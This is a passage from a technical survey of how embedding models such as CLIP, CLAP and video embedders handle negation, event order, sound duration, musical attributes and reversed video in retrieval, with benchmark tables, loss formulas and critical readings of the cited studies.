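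Kim and colleagues built a test in which every photograph contains the wanted object and only some contain the excluded one. For the query "a car is present but no traffic light", for example, every photograph shows a car, but only some show a traffic light. They report mean average precision, which is high when the correct photographs come first. CLIP scored 63.2 per cent, and removing the excluded concept's direction from the query raised this to 73.2. Adding a penalty for images that resemble the excluded concept more than the wanted one raised it to 82.8. With the largest SigLIP 2 model, the same penalty added 8.5 points on this test but only 1.3 points to R@5 on NegBench, so NegBench, the usual benchmark, reflects little of the penalty's benefit.

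Kim and colleagues argue that no method that uses a single query vector can do more than ignore the excluded concept. Their proof covers only the part of the loss that pulls matching pairs together. Subtracting enough of a concept does make its component negative, and a separate penalty can amount to the same thing. For a wanted vector u, an unwanted vector v and an image x,

$$u\cdot x-\lambda\,v\cdot x=(u-\lambda v)\cdot x$$

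A plain difference of two scores is therefore a search with one vector. Splitting helps because u never contained the excluded concept. In the rain example, the query "rain" alone ranks the quiet recording first, 1.00 to 0.71, and subtracting half the thunder score widens the gap to 1.00 against 0.35. By contrast, Kuan and Lee's correction has to remove the thunder that the caption put in before it can begin to exclude it. A penalty that depends on a threshold, like Kim and colleagues', cannot be reproduced by a search with one vector. *Not Just What's There* (2026) also identifies the excluded content first and then lowers the scores of images that match it.

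A filter goes further and removes every item that seems to contain the excluded object. This is risky because the similarity score is an imperfect detector. In Pokhrel and colleagues' data, an image containing a given object scored higher for that object than an image without it about 90 per cent of the time, judged by an object detector's labels. *OSCAR* (2026), which plans searches that combine a picture with a text, compared three filters based on several searches for unwanted content. The best filter removed an image only if all those searches returned it. Stricter filters discarded more correct images, which no later step could restore.

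Splitting a query also works only if the excluded part is something the model can search for. For "a skier not looking at the camera", a search for skiers or cameras cannot show which way the skier is looking. Even when the excluded part is an object, such as a toaster, an image where it is small or hidden can score as low as an image without one.

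## The order and length of sounds: where CLAP fails

Some queries depend on when a sound occurs, how long it lasts or what it overlaps with, and not just on whether it occurs. For example, "a dog barks, then a man speaks" and "a man speaks, then a dog barks" describe the same two sounds in opposite orders. Most CLAP-style models perform close to chance at choosing between two such captions.

### What recordings add to the problem

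Simultaneous sounds add up in the same spectrogram, unlike objects in a photograph, where the one in front hides whatever is behind it. A loud sound can still mask a faint one. *Robust Audio-Text Retrieval via Cross-Modal Attention and Hybrid Loss* (Liu, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for "car engine" that returned a clip of wind noise because the engine in the right recording was too faint.

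Captions for recordings are also scarce and short. According to *Estimated Audio-Caption Correspondences Improve Language-Based Audio Retrieval* (2024), AudioCaps has about 51,000 clips of roughly ten seconds, with captions averaging 9.8 words. WavCaps is larger, with 403,000 recordings, but a language model wrote its one-sentence captions from the recordings' metadata. *Audio-text Retrieval in Context* (2022) found that only a small fraction of the captions in AudioCaps and Clotho contain expressions of time. Of those, 94 per cent give no clear order, as in "A woman talks nearby as water pours", so a model can match them by recognising the sounds alone.

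The encoder then pools the whole clip into one vector, usually by averaging the vectors of its frames, which are short slices of the recording. As with video, the average does not depend on the order of the frame vectors. If each frame's vector depended only on the sound at that moment, a bark followed by speech would have the same average as speech followed by a bark. Attention layers can prevent this by letting each frame's vector depend on the rest of the clip, so the vectors for the speech can differ depending on whether it comes before or after the bark.

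A short sound contributes little to the average vector of a long recording. If a three-second sound's vector is at right angles to the vector of a steady background, the average has a similarity of 0.39 to the sound's vector in a ten-second clip, but only 0.01 in a five-minute recording.

*SCLAP* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) replaces plain averaging with learned weights. In training, the model assigns a weight to every frame and every word piece and matches the two sequences from beginning to end. For a search, it uses the weights to pool each sequence into one vector. On recordings of one to five minutes, mean average precision over the first ten results rose from 21.5 to 24.8 per cent. An older method of weighting frames reached 23.9, and the gap between the two methods is within the variation between training runs. On Clotho's clips of 15 to 30 seconds, no method was clearly better. Averaging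 thus seems to harm retrieval of long recordings but to make little difference on the usual benchmarks, which hardly test timing. The matching also assumes that a caption mentions sounds in the order they occur, but "a dog barks after a man speaks" reverses that order. Kaloga and Kodrasi argue that the learned weights soften this restriction.

### CompA

Ghosh, Seth and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic test of these abilities in *CompA*. They showed why the problem had gone unnoticed. Shuffling the words of the captions in AudioCaps and Clotho lowered CLAP's R@1 by only about four percentage points on average, and most of the test captions seem to describe a single sound.

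Their benchmark has two parts. CompA-order has 400 items, each with two real recordings of the same two sounds in opposite orders and a caption for each. In 100 of the items, a third recording has both sounds at once. CompA-attribute has 200 items with generated audio, in which two sounds exchange a property or a source, so that static hiss and random notes become static notes and random hiss. The scoring follows Winoground, with a caption test, a recording test and a group test that requires passing both. The table gives the scores in per cent:

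| | Order: caption | Order: recording | Order: group | Attribute: caption | Attribute: recording | Attribute: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.6 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
| Chance, as published | 19.7 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft's CLAP | 22.8 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 33.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| LAION-CLAP | 24.0 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 34.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Ghosh and colleagues' CLAP | 33.8 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 42.4 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
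| CompA-CLAP | 40.7 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 15.1 |

The chance level of 19.7 per cent for order takes into account the items with three recordings, which random scores pass only one time in 27. The published chance level for the group test does not take them into account. Random scores pass the group test on these items one time in 60, so the correct group level for order is about 12.9 per cent.

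Ghosh and colleagues' description of existing models as slightly better than chance is true only of the caption test. In the recording test, which corresponds to a text search, the two older models scored less than half the chance level. A likely reason, as on Winoground, is that the two captions have nearly the same vector, so the same recording scores higher for both.

### Composing recordings for training

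Altered captions can teach a model about order only if the recordings contain several sounds, and most of LAION-CLAP's training clips contain just one. Ghosh and colleagues tried to generate suitable recordings with text-to-audio systems, but the results often lacked the sounds named in the caption. They therefore trained CompA-CLAP in two stages with real recordings.

For the first stage, GPT-4 wrote captions for about 110,000 clips from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled audio, using labels that give the start and end of each sound. Two people corrected the captions. GPT-4 also wrote three wrong captions per clip by changing the order, the preposition or the source of a sound while keeping the result plausible. For the second stage, the researchers cut out about 500,000 single sounds and joined or overlaid up to four at a time, producing 251,000 new clips. Each had up to seven correct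 captions, some covering only part of the scene, and up to seven wrong ones. The loss compares each wrong caption only with its own clip, unlike the loss used to train NegCLIP.

Either stage alone raised the group score on order from 11.5 per cent to between 20 and 21 per cent, and the two together raised it to 33.9 per cent. The score on attributes stayed almost the same. Ordinary retrieval also hardly changed. R@1 rose from 35.9 to 36.1 per cent on AudioCaps and fell from 17.0 to 16.8 per cent on Clotho.

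The recording score for order more than doubled, a much better result than altered captions have achieved with pictures. But the test recordings come from the same part of AudioSet as the training clips, and the new captions, which state the correct order, may have helped as much as the wrong ones. CompA-CLAP still did poorly with rare sounds, with similar sounds such as two human noises, and with prepositions absent from its training data.

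### T-CLAP and generated audio

In *T-CLAP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) focused on order. They built 50,000 ten-second clips from the sounds in ESC-50, captioned each by joining its labels with phrases such as "followed by", and reversed the labels to make a wrong caption. They also had a language model reorder the events in AudioCaps and Clotho captions. The language model tended to mark the order with "first" or a comma, which the model being trained could learn to spot, so they used both kinds of example in training.

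Their fine-tuning of LAION-CLAP adds a second loss to the usual one, with a weight of 0.5. For a recording a, its caption t and the reordered caption t̂, it is

$$L_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot t_i)}{\exp(a_i\cdot t_i)+\exp(a_i\cdot\hat t_i)}$$

The formula has no temperature. If the vectors have length one and the right caption scores 0.1 higher than the wrong one, its probability is only 0.525, so training continues to widen the gap even though the ranking is already correct. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the same gap would give a probability of 0.99995 and leave almost no training signal.

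The model scored the right caption above the reordered one for 87.2 per cent of recordings, up from 56.2 per cent. Yuan and colleagues call this test text-to-audio, although it compares two captions for one recording. When the model chose between two recordings for one caption, as in a search, accuracy rose from 53.2 to 72.0 per cent. This second test used only clips joined from ESC-50 sounds, much like those in training, so it does not show how well the improvement carries over to natural recordings. In the first test, patterns in the language model's wording may have made the wrong captions easier to identify.

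The improvement also affected generated audio. AudioLDM, which produces sound from text, receives its prompt as a CLAP vector. If two prompts that list the same sounds in opposite orders have nearly the same vector, the generator has little information about which sound should come first. Yuan and colleagues trained one version of AudioLDM with LAION-CLAP and another with T-CLAP for the same number of steps. With T-CLAP, listeners' average rating rose from 2.8 to 3.8 for correct timing and from 3.5 to 3.7 for overall quality. T-CLAP had also trained on 1.9 million additional captioned clips, which may have improved the quality. Those clips are a less likely reason for the better timing, because none had reordered captions.

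### ReasonAudio: searching by order, overlap and duration

In the CompA and T-CLAP tests, a model chooses between two or three candidates. *ReasonAudio*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests search over a whole collection, with 1,100 queries and 11,000 clips. The researchers composed 10,000 of the clips from 200 single sounds, using up to eight per clip. The sounds follow one another in 6,000 of these clips and overlap in the other 4,000. Because the researchers placed every sound, they know exactly when each one starts and ends.

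There are 200 queries each on negation, order, overlap and duration, and another 200 that mix these conditions. A further 100 handwritten queries search 1,000 natural recordings. The table shows how often the first result was correct, in per cent. The overall score also counts the quality of the first ten results:

| System | Negation | Order | Overlap | Duration | Mixed | Natural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
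| CLAP | 2.0 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| OmniEmbed-7B | 5.5 | 24.5 | 18.0 | 6.5 | 28.0 | 16.0 | 20.7 |
| Best of 11 systems on each task | 10.0 | 24.5 | 29.5 | 14.5 | 28.0 | 19.0 | 20.7 |
| Machine-written captions, text search | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Perfect descriptions, text search | 17.5 | 65.0 | 89.0 | 38.0 | 98.5 | – | – |

OmniEmbed-7B, a multimodal language model adapted to produce embeddings, had the best overall score. On the natural recordings, however, CLAP found a correct first result slightly more often than any other system. A three-point difference on only 100 queries is weak evidence, but it suggests that success on composed clips may not predict success on natural recordings. The duration scores are especially low given that an average of 46 clips satisfied each query.

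A search can fail because the system does not recognise the sounds, or because it recognises them but ignores the order or length specified in the query. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with two controls.

For the first, they replaced every composed clip with an accurate text description and searched the descriptions with a text embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding. This removes errors in recognising sounds, so any remaining failures come from comparing the query with the text. The last two rows of the table use the same text model, so the large difference between them on order, overlap and mixed queries comes from poor machine-written captions. But on negation, even accurate descriptions gave a correct first result for only 17.5 per cent of queries, although about five clips satisfied each query. A system that recognised every sound would therefore still need a better way to compare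 queries with clips.

The 65.0 per cent on order may overstate how well the text model uses order. When a query names two sounds, about half of the clips that contain one after the other will have them in the requested order, so a system that ignored order could be right about half the time. CLAP's 3.5 per cent is well below half, too low for order alone to explain, so CLAP probably often failed to find clips with the right sounds. The 98.5 per cent on mixed queries may be high because a query with several conditions probably names more sounds, and few clips contain them all.

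The second control keeps the sounds the same and varies only the condition. Each of the 160 questions, 40 per ability, has two clips that contain the required sounds, but only one clip satisfies the query. OmniEmbed-7B chose by cosine similarity and was right 53.8 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Its generative backbone, the language model it was built from, was right 70.6 per cent of the time when asked to choose between the same clips. People were right 95.6 per cent of the time, so the questions are not inherently hard.

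The averages combine very different results. On negation, the embedder scored 30.0 per cent and the backbone 75.0. The embedder's score, far below 50, fits the pattern found with NegEval-Audio, where naming a sound to exclude it raises the ranking of recordings that contain it. On order, the embedder scored 67.5 per cent and the backbone 85.0, and on overlap they were almost equal, at 75.0 and 77.5. The backbone can therefore judge some conditions that the embedder's similarity score does not reflect. However, the experiment does not show that compression into one vector causes the gap, because the backbone also receives the query together with the clips, and the embedder was made by training the backbone further.

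On duration, the averages imply scores of 42.5 per cent for the embedder and 45.0 per cent for the backbone, while people scored 97.5 per cent. With 40 questions, both models' scores are consistent with guessing. A richer comparison of query and clip would probably not be enough to fix this, since the model that receives both together also fails. It may never have learned to measure how long a sound lasts.

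### Recordings that sound alike

Searches also go wrong when two recordings sound alike but have different causes, as heavy rain and frying food might. Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a test of this for *Omni-Embed-Audio*, their embedder based on a multimodal language model. For each recording, they used an existing CLAP-style model to find the 20 most similar ones, then kept those whose captions differed most in meaning. They adjusted the cut-offs until listeners found sampled pairs easy to confuse. GPT-5.1 then wrote queries that describe one recording and exclude what is in the other.

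A model succeeds on a query if its first ten results include the right recording but not that recording's double. Averaged over three collections, Omni-Embed-Audio succeeded on 34.6 per cent of queries and the best CLAP-style models on 30.3 per cent. In ordinary retrieval, Omni-Embed-Audio was about as good as M2D-CLAP, one of those models.

Yoo and colleagues attribute Omni-Embed-Audio's advantage mainly to its audio vectors. The average cosine distance between the two recordings in a pair was 0.317 for Omni-Embed-Audio and 0.223 for M2D-CLAP. But LAION-CLAP had almost the same distance as Omni-Embed-Audio, 0.311, and succeeded for only 24.7 per cent of queries. Distances in different spaces are hard to compare, because one model may spread all its vectors more widely than another. Rankings avoid this problem. When Yoo and colleagues ranked each collection by similarity to the right recording,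 the other recording in the pair came 37th on average for Omni-Embed-Audio, 26th for M2D-CLAP and 24th for LAION-CLAP. These ranks support their explanation better than the distances do.

Another of their experiments counts against it. They deleted the excluded part of each query, so that "male speech without a female voice" became "male speech". Every model then separated the pairs better, with the success rate rising by 6.9 points for Omni-Embed-Audio, to about 41 per cent, and by 14.9 points for M2D-CLAP. If M2D-CLAP started from its published 30.3 per cent, it reached about 45, ahead of Omni-Embed-Audio. The audio vectors were the same in both conditions, so Omni-Embed-Audio's original advantage probably came more from its query vector, which the excluded words distorted less.

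The study also gives two reasons for caution about audio retrieval scores in general. WavCaps, a common training set, contains 17.7 per cent of the AudioCaps test clips and 61.0 per cent of the Clotho ones, so models trained on it without removing those clips are tested partly on their own training data. Real searches on Freesound, a website for sharing recordings, average 1.8 tokens, according to a study that Yoo and colleagues cite. Few searches that short can specify an order or a duration, though people may keep them short because longer ones do not work.

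### Tempo, key and chords

Captions of music need details that captions of everyday noises do not, such as which instrument plays the melody. Cheng and Lerch (2026) tested such details in *Don't CLAP* because researchers use CLAP similarity to measure how well generated music follows its prompt. They annotated 400 recordings, each with two instruments, and made incorrect captions by swapping the instruments' timbres, their roles as lead and accompaniment, or their order of entry. Four music–text models scored the correct caption higher between 43 and 52 per cent of the time on average, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

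A stricter test of order used pairs of mixes made from 300 sets of separate instrument tracks, with the mixes in each pair differing only in which instrument enters first. The four models scored between 49.7 and 53.8 per cent. A high CLAP score is therefore no evidence that the instruments enter in the order the prompt requested.

Swapping the instruments moved the text vector by a median cosine distance of 0.007 to 0.030, compared with 0.062 to 0.122 for a paraphrase. Cheng and Lerch conclude that the failure is already in the text embedding. But a small distance doesn't mean the information is missing. After a swap, the two captions' similarities to a recording could still differ by 0.12 to 0.24 if the audio vector pointed in the right direction, which would be enough to rank them correctly. As with left and right in pictures, the text vector may contain the difference, but in a direction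 that has little to do with the recording.

Queries about tempo, key and chords are harder still. CLAP-style models can retrieve music by genre and mood, but they often fail on requests like the example in *FIGMA*, by Anand, Seth and colleagues (2026), of a track in F major at 110 beats per minute with the chords Am–F–C–G. The researchers found that cutting long captions to their first 50 tokens hardly changed the retrieval scores. They conclude that the models do not use the rest of the caption, though the result would be the same if the models used all of it but had not learned to match musical details. Fine-tuning LAION-CLAP on detailed captions brought only small gains, so they attribute the failures to the training objective rather than the data.

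FIGMA keeps an existing music encoder and an existing text encoder frozen and trains about 22 million parameters on top of them. To the usual comparison of whole clips and captions, it adds one between the clip's F frames and the caption's tokens:

$$s_{\text{frame}}(a,t)=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max_j\;a_i\cdot t_j$$

The score is the average of each frame's similarity to its best-matching token. Training gives a contrastive loss on this score a weight of 0.4 and the ordinary loss a weight of 0.6. A frame can thus match "F major" without that phrase having to share one vector with the rest of the caption. But the formula has no term for order. If each frame's vector recorded only the current chord, Am–F–C–G would get the same score when played backwards, so any information about the sequence has to come from the layers that combine frames.

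Anand and colleagues also built a training set of 380,000 clips. Software estimated each clip's tempo, beat, key and chords, and a language model turned the estimates into captions, mentioning them in random order. The table gives R@1 for finding music from text, in per cent:

| Test set | Best earlier model | FIGMA |
|---|---|---|
| MusicBench | 28.4 | 34.5 |
| FMACaps | 7.5 | 13.0 |
| Their own test set, FGMCaps | 2.2 | 26.2 |

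FMACaps is the fairest of these tests. The training set includes clips from MusicBench, and the captions of FGMCaps come from the same software and language model as the training captions, so FIGMA was trained on similar wording. The relative gain on FMACaps is still large, at 73 per cent, but the right track ranked first for only about one query in eight. FIGMA also uses different encoders from the CLAP models, so the new loss may not account for all of the gain.

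The frame-by-frame comparison happens only in training. The code that Anand and colleagues released searches with one 512-number vector per clip and one per query, as CLAP does. If the gains do come from tempo and key, a single vector can hold at least some of this information in a form that cosine similarity can use. In a more direct test, the researchers changed one attribute of a caption at a time, such as the key or the beats per minute, and used the altered captions as wrong candidates. FIGMA ranked the right caption first for 34 to 43 per cent of the clips.

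## Forward and reversed video: why opposite actions look alike

A video of someone opening a laptop can contain nearly the same frames as a video of someone closing it, but in reverse order. A search can tell them apart only if its vectors record the direction of the change. The usual video retrieval tests hardly measure this, because a model can do well on them by recognising the people, objects and places in individual frames.

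### Passing the test with single frames

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, showed this by training a model on one random frame per video. In the tests the model received 12 or 32 frames per video, but its training could not have taught it anything about their order. The table compares its R@1 with that of CLIP4Clip, a video version of CLIP that trained on several frames at a time:

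| Model | Frames per training step | MSR-VTT | DiDeMo | ActivityNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame model | 1 | 41.5 | 53.9 | 47.1 |
| CLIP4Clip | 12 or 64 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 40.5 |

The single-frame model also processes the text and the frames together, which probably explains some of its lead on DiDeMo and ActivityNet. Still, a model evidently doesn't need any information about order to score this well. Du, Liu and Jin (2024) give a simple reason in *Reversed in Time*. They examined 100 test videos from MSR-VTT and found that only 10 per cent of the video–caption pairs involved time at all.

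### Adding a reversed copy of every clip

Du and colleagues built RTime, a benchmark that requires more than recognising the scene. They started from 144 pairs of opposite activities, had GPT-4 add suitable objects, and collected about 21,000 videos from the web. Annotators watched each video forwards and backwards. They dropped videos that looked much the same in both directions and rejected reversed copies that showed something impossible, such as rubbish coming out of a bin. For the rest, they wrote a caption for each direction. A model must therefore distinguish a clip of a hand pushing a cup from its reversed copy, in which the hand pulls the cup.

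RTime has three tests. The first is an ordinary search among the original clips, and the second adds the reversed copies to the collection. In the third, the model only has to choose between a clip and its reversed copy. Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026), in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, ran all three on Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a strong recent embedder built on a multimodal language model. The table shows its results next to those Du and colleagues obtained for CLIP, in per cent:

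| Model | R@1, originals only | R@1, with reversed copies | Clip or reversed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.7 | 28.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 89.5 | 55.5 | 62.8 |

With reversed copies in the collection, a model has to find the right scene and then pick the right direction, so its R@1 should be roughly the product of the other two scores. For CLIP the product is 28.8 per cent, the same as the measured value. The estimate is within a point of the measured value for seven of the eight models that Du and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B the estimate is 56.2 per cent, so nearly the whole drop from 89.5 comes from confusing clips with their own reversed copies.

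### A margin of about 0.009

Oyama and colleagues looked for the cause in the vectors. A clip and its reversed copy have an average cosine similarity of 0.951, while the two captions differ clearly. Write v and ṽ for the vectors of the two clips, and t and t̃ for those of their captions. The forward query prefers the right clip by a margin m, and the reversed query by a margin m̃:

$$m=t\cdot v-t\cdot\tilde v,\qquad \tilde m=\tilde t\cdot\tilde v-\tilde t\cdot v$$

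Adding the two gives

$$m+\tilde m=(t-\tilde t)\cdot(v-\tilde v)$$

The average margin is therefore half the dot product of two difference vectors, one between the captions and one between the clips. Over 990 test pairs, the caption difference has an average length of 0.669 and the clip difference an average length of 0.290. The average cosine between them is 0.089, so they are nearly at right angles. Multiplying these numbers gives

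$$\tfrac12\times0.669\times0.290\times0.089\approx0.009$$

This is a rough figure, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. The researchers also subtracted the average video vector and the average text vector before measuring, which changes the lengths slightly.

If the two differences pointed in the same direction, the margin would be 0.097, about eleven times as large. The poor alignment therefore reduces the margin more than the closeness of the two clips does. The same problem occurred with left and right in photographs.

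Many queries have a negative margin even though the average is 0.009. If the margins are normally distributed, an accuracy of 62.8 per cent implies a standard deviation of about 0.026. Both queries scored higher with their own clip in only 32 per cent of pairs. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that the same clip scored higher for both queries in about six pairs out of ten.

### Where the information fades

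A video passes through the 36 layers of the language model before the last one produces the vector. To find out where the model represents time, Oyama and colleagues froze it and trained small retrieval layers and probes on the output of each layer, numbered from 0. One of the retrieval tests, SSv2-Template, comes from Lei and colleagues. Its queries describe an action without naming the object, such as throwing something in the air and catching it. The scores are in per cent:

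| Test | At an earlier layer | At the output |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, SSv2-Template | 56.5 (layer 28) | 44.6 |
| Retrieval, RTime with reversed copies | 42.6 (layer 29) | 38.6 |
| Probe, which of two opposite actions | 84.8 (layer 25) | 77.6 |
| Probe, which clip runs forwards | 82.2 (layer 15) | 65.6 |
| Probe, which pair of opposite actions | 79.3 (layer 25) | 79.0 |

The last row is a control. Appearance alone is enough to tell clips of opening or closing from clips of folding or unfolding, and that information lasts to the output. Information about direction peaks between layers 15 and 29 and then partly disappears, while retrieval on MSR-VTT keeps improving up to the last layer.

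The researchers also stopped the frames from exchanging information from a given layer onwards. Starting at layer 12 lowered the score for telling opposite actions apart by 10.6 points, while starting at layer 24 changed no score by more than half a point, so the model must combine the frames between those layers. A second model, InternVL2-8B-RA, showed a similar but flatter pattern. The probe for forward clips is harder to interpret. It was already right 75.1 per cent of the time at the first layer, so it probably relies partly on simpler cues than a recognised action.

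A search thus misses whether an action runs forward or in reverse because the network loses some of this information in its last layers, and most of what remains in the vector lies along a direction that the comparison with the query does not measure.

### Learning about time from text alone

In *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) trained embedding models to distinguish opposite actions without using any video in training. Their method, TARA, prompts a multimodal language model to summarize a video or a sentence in one word. It uses the internal vector from which the model would produce that word as the embedding.

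Training uses 20,000 sentence triplets with a contrastive loss. In one, "The mechanic closes the tool box" has to match "The mechanic closes the box" rather than "The mechanic opens the tool box". Only 5 per cent of the triplets concern time, and the others cover negation, instructions for editing a scene, and ordinary contradictions. Training takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

With Tarsier 2, a video description model, accuracy at choosing between an RTime clip and its reversed copy rose from 58.8 to 67.2 per cent. Bagad and Zisserman also tested Chirality in Action (CiA), which uses ordinary recordings of opposite actions instead of reversed clips. When the collection held only an action and its opposite, so that chance was 50 per cent, mean average precision rose from 67.4 to 81.1 per cent on kitchen videos (EPIC) and from 60.5 to 71.4 per cent on household videos (Charades).

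Training on text alone improves video search, which is surprising. Bagad and Zisserman attribute this partly to the modality gap shrinking during training. But the gap does not affect text searches of a collection that contains only videos, so closing it cannot by itself produce these gains. Their observation that the same layers process sentences and videos is more convincing, because a change that separates "opens" from "closes" in text can then also separate the videos.

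They also prove that the text-to-video loss is at least as large as the text-only loss and at most a constant multiple of it, so that reducing one reduces the other. The proof assumes that a video's vector equals its caption's vector plus a constant and independent random noise. If that held for opposite actions, the dot product of the clip difference and the caption difference would average about 0.669², or 0.45. The numbers for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B give about 0.017. The proof therefore assumes an agreement between video and text that is missing, at least for that model before training.

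### What the training costs

Tarsier 2 was poor at retrieval before the training, so there was little ability to damage. Oyama and colleagues measured general retrieval as the average R@1 over six collections whose captions mostly describe what is visible, and TARA raised Tarsier 2 from 12.3 to 48.4 per cent. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B was already good at retrieval, and its average fell from 58.4 to 44.8 per cent when they applied the same recipe. Bagad and Zisserman also report a drop for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, from 79.8 to 70.2 per cent in R@5 on a version of MSR-VTT.

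The fall to 44.8 may somewhat overstate the loss. Oyama and colleagues had to rebuild the training triplets from other sources, and their version lowered R@5 on MSR-VTT to 64.5 per cent, a larger drop than the original caused. They also took the triplets about time from RTime's training captions, which gives TARA an advantage on RTime.

Even so, search on RTime improved only slightly. Accuracy at choosing between a clip and its reversed copy rose from 62.8 to 75.1 per cent, but R@1 with reversed copies in the collection rose only from 55.5 to 57.2 per cent. The model had become worse at finding the right scene. In one training run, its R@1 among the original clips was 80.3 per cent, down from 89.5.

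A further run suggests that most of the damage to general retrieval comes from retraining a good video embedder on text, not from the triplets about time. When the researchers replaced those 1,000 triplets with ordinary ones, most of the gains on opposite actions disappeared, but general R@1 was still only 47.3 per cent.

### Changing little except the direction

Training on videos also lowers general retrieval accuracy, though by less. Oyama and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B on about 24,000 clips, with reversed and shuffled copies as hard negatives. General R@1 fell to 54.7 per cent, or to 50.1 per cent when they trained all the language model's weights. The training moved the clips' embeddings relative to one another. When all those weights were trained, only 62 per cent of an MSR-VTT clip's ten nearest neighbours remained among its ten nearest.

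Their remedy adds a loss that holds each vector near its old position. With v⁰ and t⁰ for the vectors from the original model, this "keep loss" is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}=\big(1-\cos(v,v^0)\big)+\big(1-\cos(t,t^0)\big)$$

A second loss acts on the two margins of each clip and its reversed copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\tfrac12\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-m/\tau}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{-\tilde m/\tau}\big)\Big]$$

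The temperature τ is 0.05. At the original average margin of 0.009, each loss term is about 0.61, only slightly below the 0.69 it would be for a tie. At a margin of 0.1 it would be 0.13, so separating the clips substantially reduces the loss.

Finally, they train only layers 12 to 23, where the model combines the frames. They use a technique called LoRA, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices. These matrices amount to 0.15 per cent of the language model's parameters. They also train two small output layers, one for video and one for text. The finished model still produces one vector per clip.

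The table shows the results in per cent. The CiA columns give mean average precision for an action against its opposite:

| Training | General R@1 | RTime with reversed copies, R@1 | RTime, clip or reversed copy | CiA, Charades | CiA, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 55.5 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| TARA | 44.8 | 57.2 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| TARA with keep loss on text | 57.8 | 59.8 | 67.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 |
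| Reversed clips, neither new loss | 54.7 | 57.8 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| Reversed clips, keep loss | 58.4 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| Reversed clips, both new losses | 58.4 | 63.2 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 75.3 |

The keep loss preserves general retrieval but reduces what the model learns about time, and the pair loss restores most of it. The CiA results are more convincing than the RTime results, because training used other RTime clips but nothing from Charades or EPIC. For InternVL2-8B-RA, R@1 on RTime with reversed copies rose from 45.3 to 54.0 per cent, and general retrieval improved slightly.

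The difference between the clip vectors grew in length from 0.29 to 0.45, the difference between the caption vectors grew from 0.67 to 0.73, and the cosine between these two differences rose from 0.09 to 0.21. Multiplying roughly as before gives an average margin of 0.034, four times the original. The clip vectors can separate this much while staying near their original positions. Clips in the general collections kept an average cosine of 0.984 to their original vectors, which corresponds to a move of about 0.18 each. Two clips that move that far in opposite directions can end up 0.36 farther apart, more than twice the actual increase of 0.16.

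Across 28 variants of the training, general R@1 had a correlation of 0.92 with how close the vectors stayed to their old positions, and was much less related to how far the weights had moved. Training without the keep loss and then averaging the new weights with the old ones gave about the same results as using the loss, though it requires choosing how much of each set of weights to use.

The choice of layers mattered less. On RTime with reversed copies, adapting only the last 12 layers gave 62.1 per cent, adapting the middle layers gave 63.2, and adapting all layers gave 63.8. The main advantage over retraining every weight is shorter training time, 5.5 hours on one graphics processor instead of 14.4, although part of that difference comes from the memory-saving methods that full training needed.

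To check that the model uses the order of the frames, the researchers played the CiA test clips backwards and kept the queries the same. A model that doesn't use frame order would score the same either way, but the improved model did worse than the original on the reversed clips. The researchers calculated that 77 to 78 per cent of the gain on CiA depends on order. Shuffling the frames removed almost all of the gain.

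Temporal and general retrieval still conflict. When the collection held an action from Charades together with unrelated actions instead of its opposite, precision fell from 29.8 to 24.7 per cent. The loss was greatest where a competing clip showed the same action with a different object. When the collection held every action, better recognition of direction did not improve the search overall on Charades, where precision stayed at about 20 per cent, but precision on EPIC rose from 23.1 to 26.2 per cent. The average over the six general collections does not show the loss on Charades.

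### Two events in the other order

RTime tests the direction of a change. *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) also tests the order of separate events, such as a man eating and then watching television. The benchmark has 500 pairs of natural clips, most under ten seconds long, and the two captions in each pair contain the same words in a different order. The scoring follows Winoground, with a video test in place of the image test. People score about 90 per cent on the text and video tests.

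Oyama and colleagues ran their models on it without further training and obtained these scores in per cent:

| Model | Text | Video | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Original model | 18.8 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Reversed clips, neither new loss | 22.8 | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| Reversed clips, both new losses | 23.7 | 10.9 | 6.2 |

All the models stay below chance, though, as on CompoSET, this does not mean that they get the order backwards.

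Vinoground's video test measures the share of pairs in which each caption matches its own clip better than the other clip. The original model scored 8.2 per cent on this test, compared with 32 per cent on the same measure for RTime. The captions probably explain the gap. RTime's captions differ in a word such as "pushes" or "pulls", while Vinoground's use the same words in a different order and so probably have more similar vectors. Training that mainly moves the video vectors can do little to separate the caption vectors, which would explain why the RTime score rose to 50 per cent and the Vinoground score only to 10.9.

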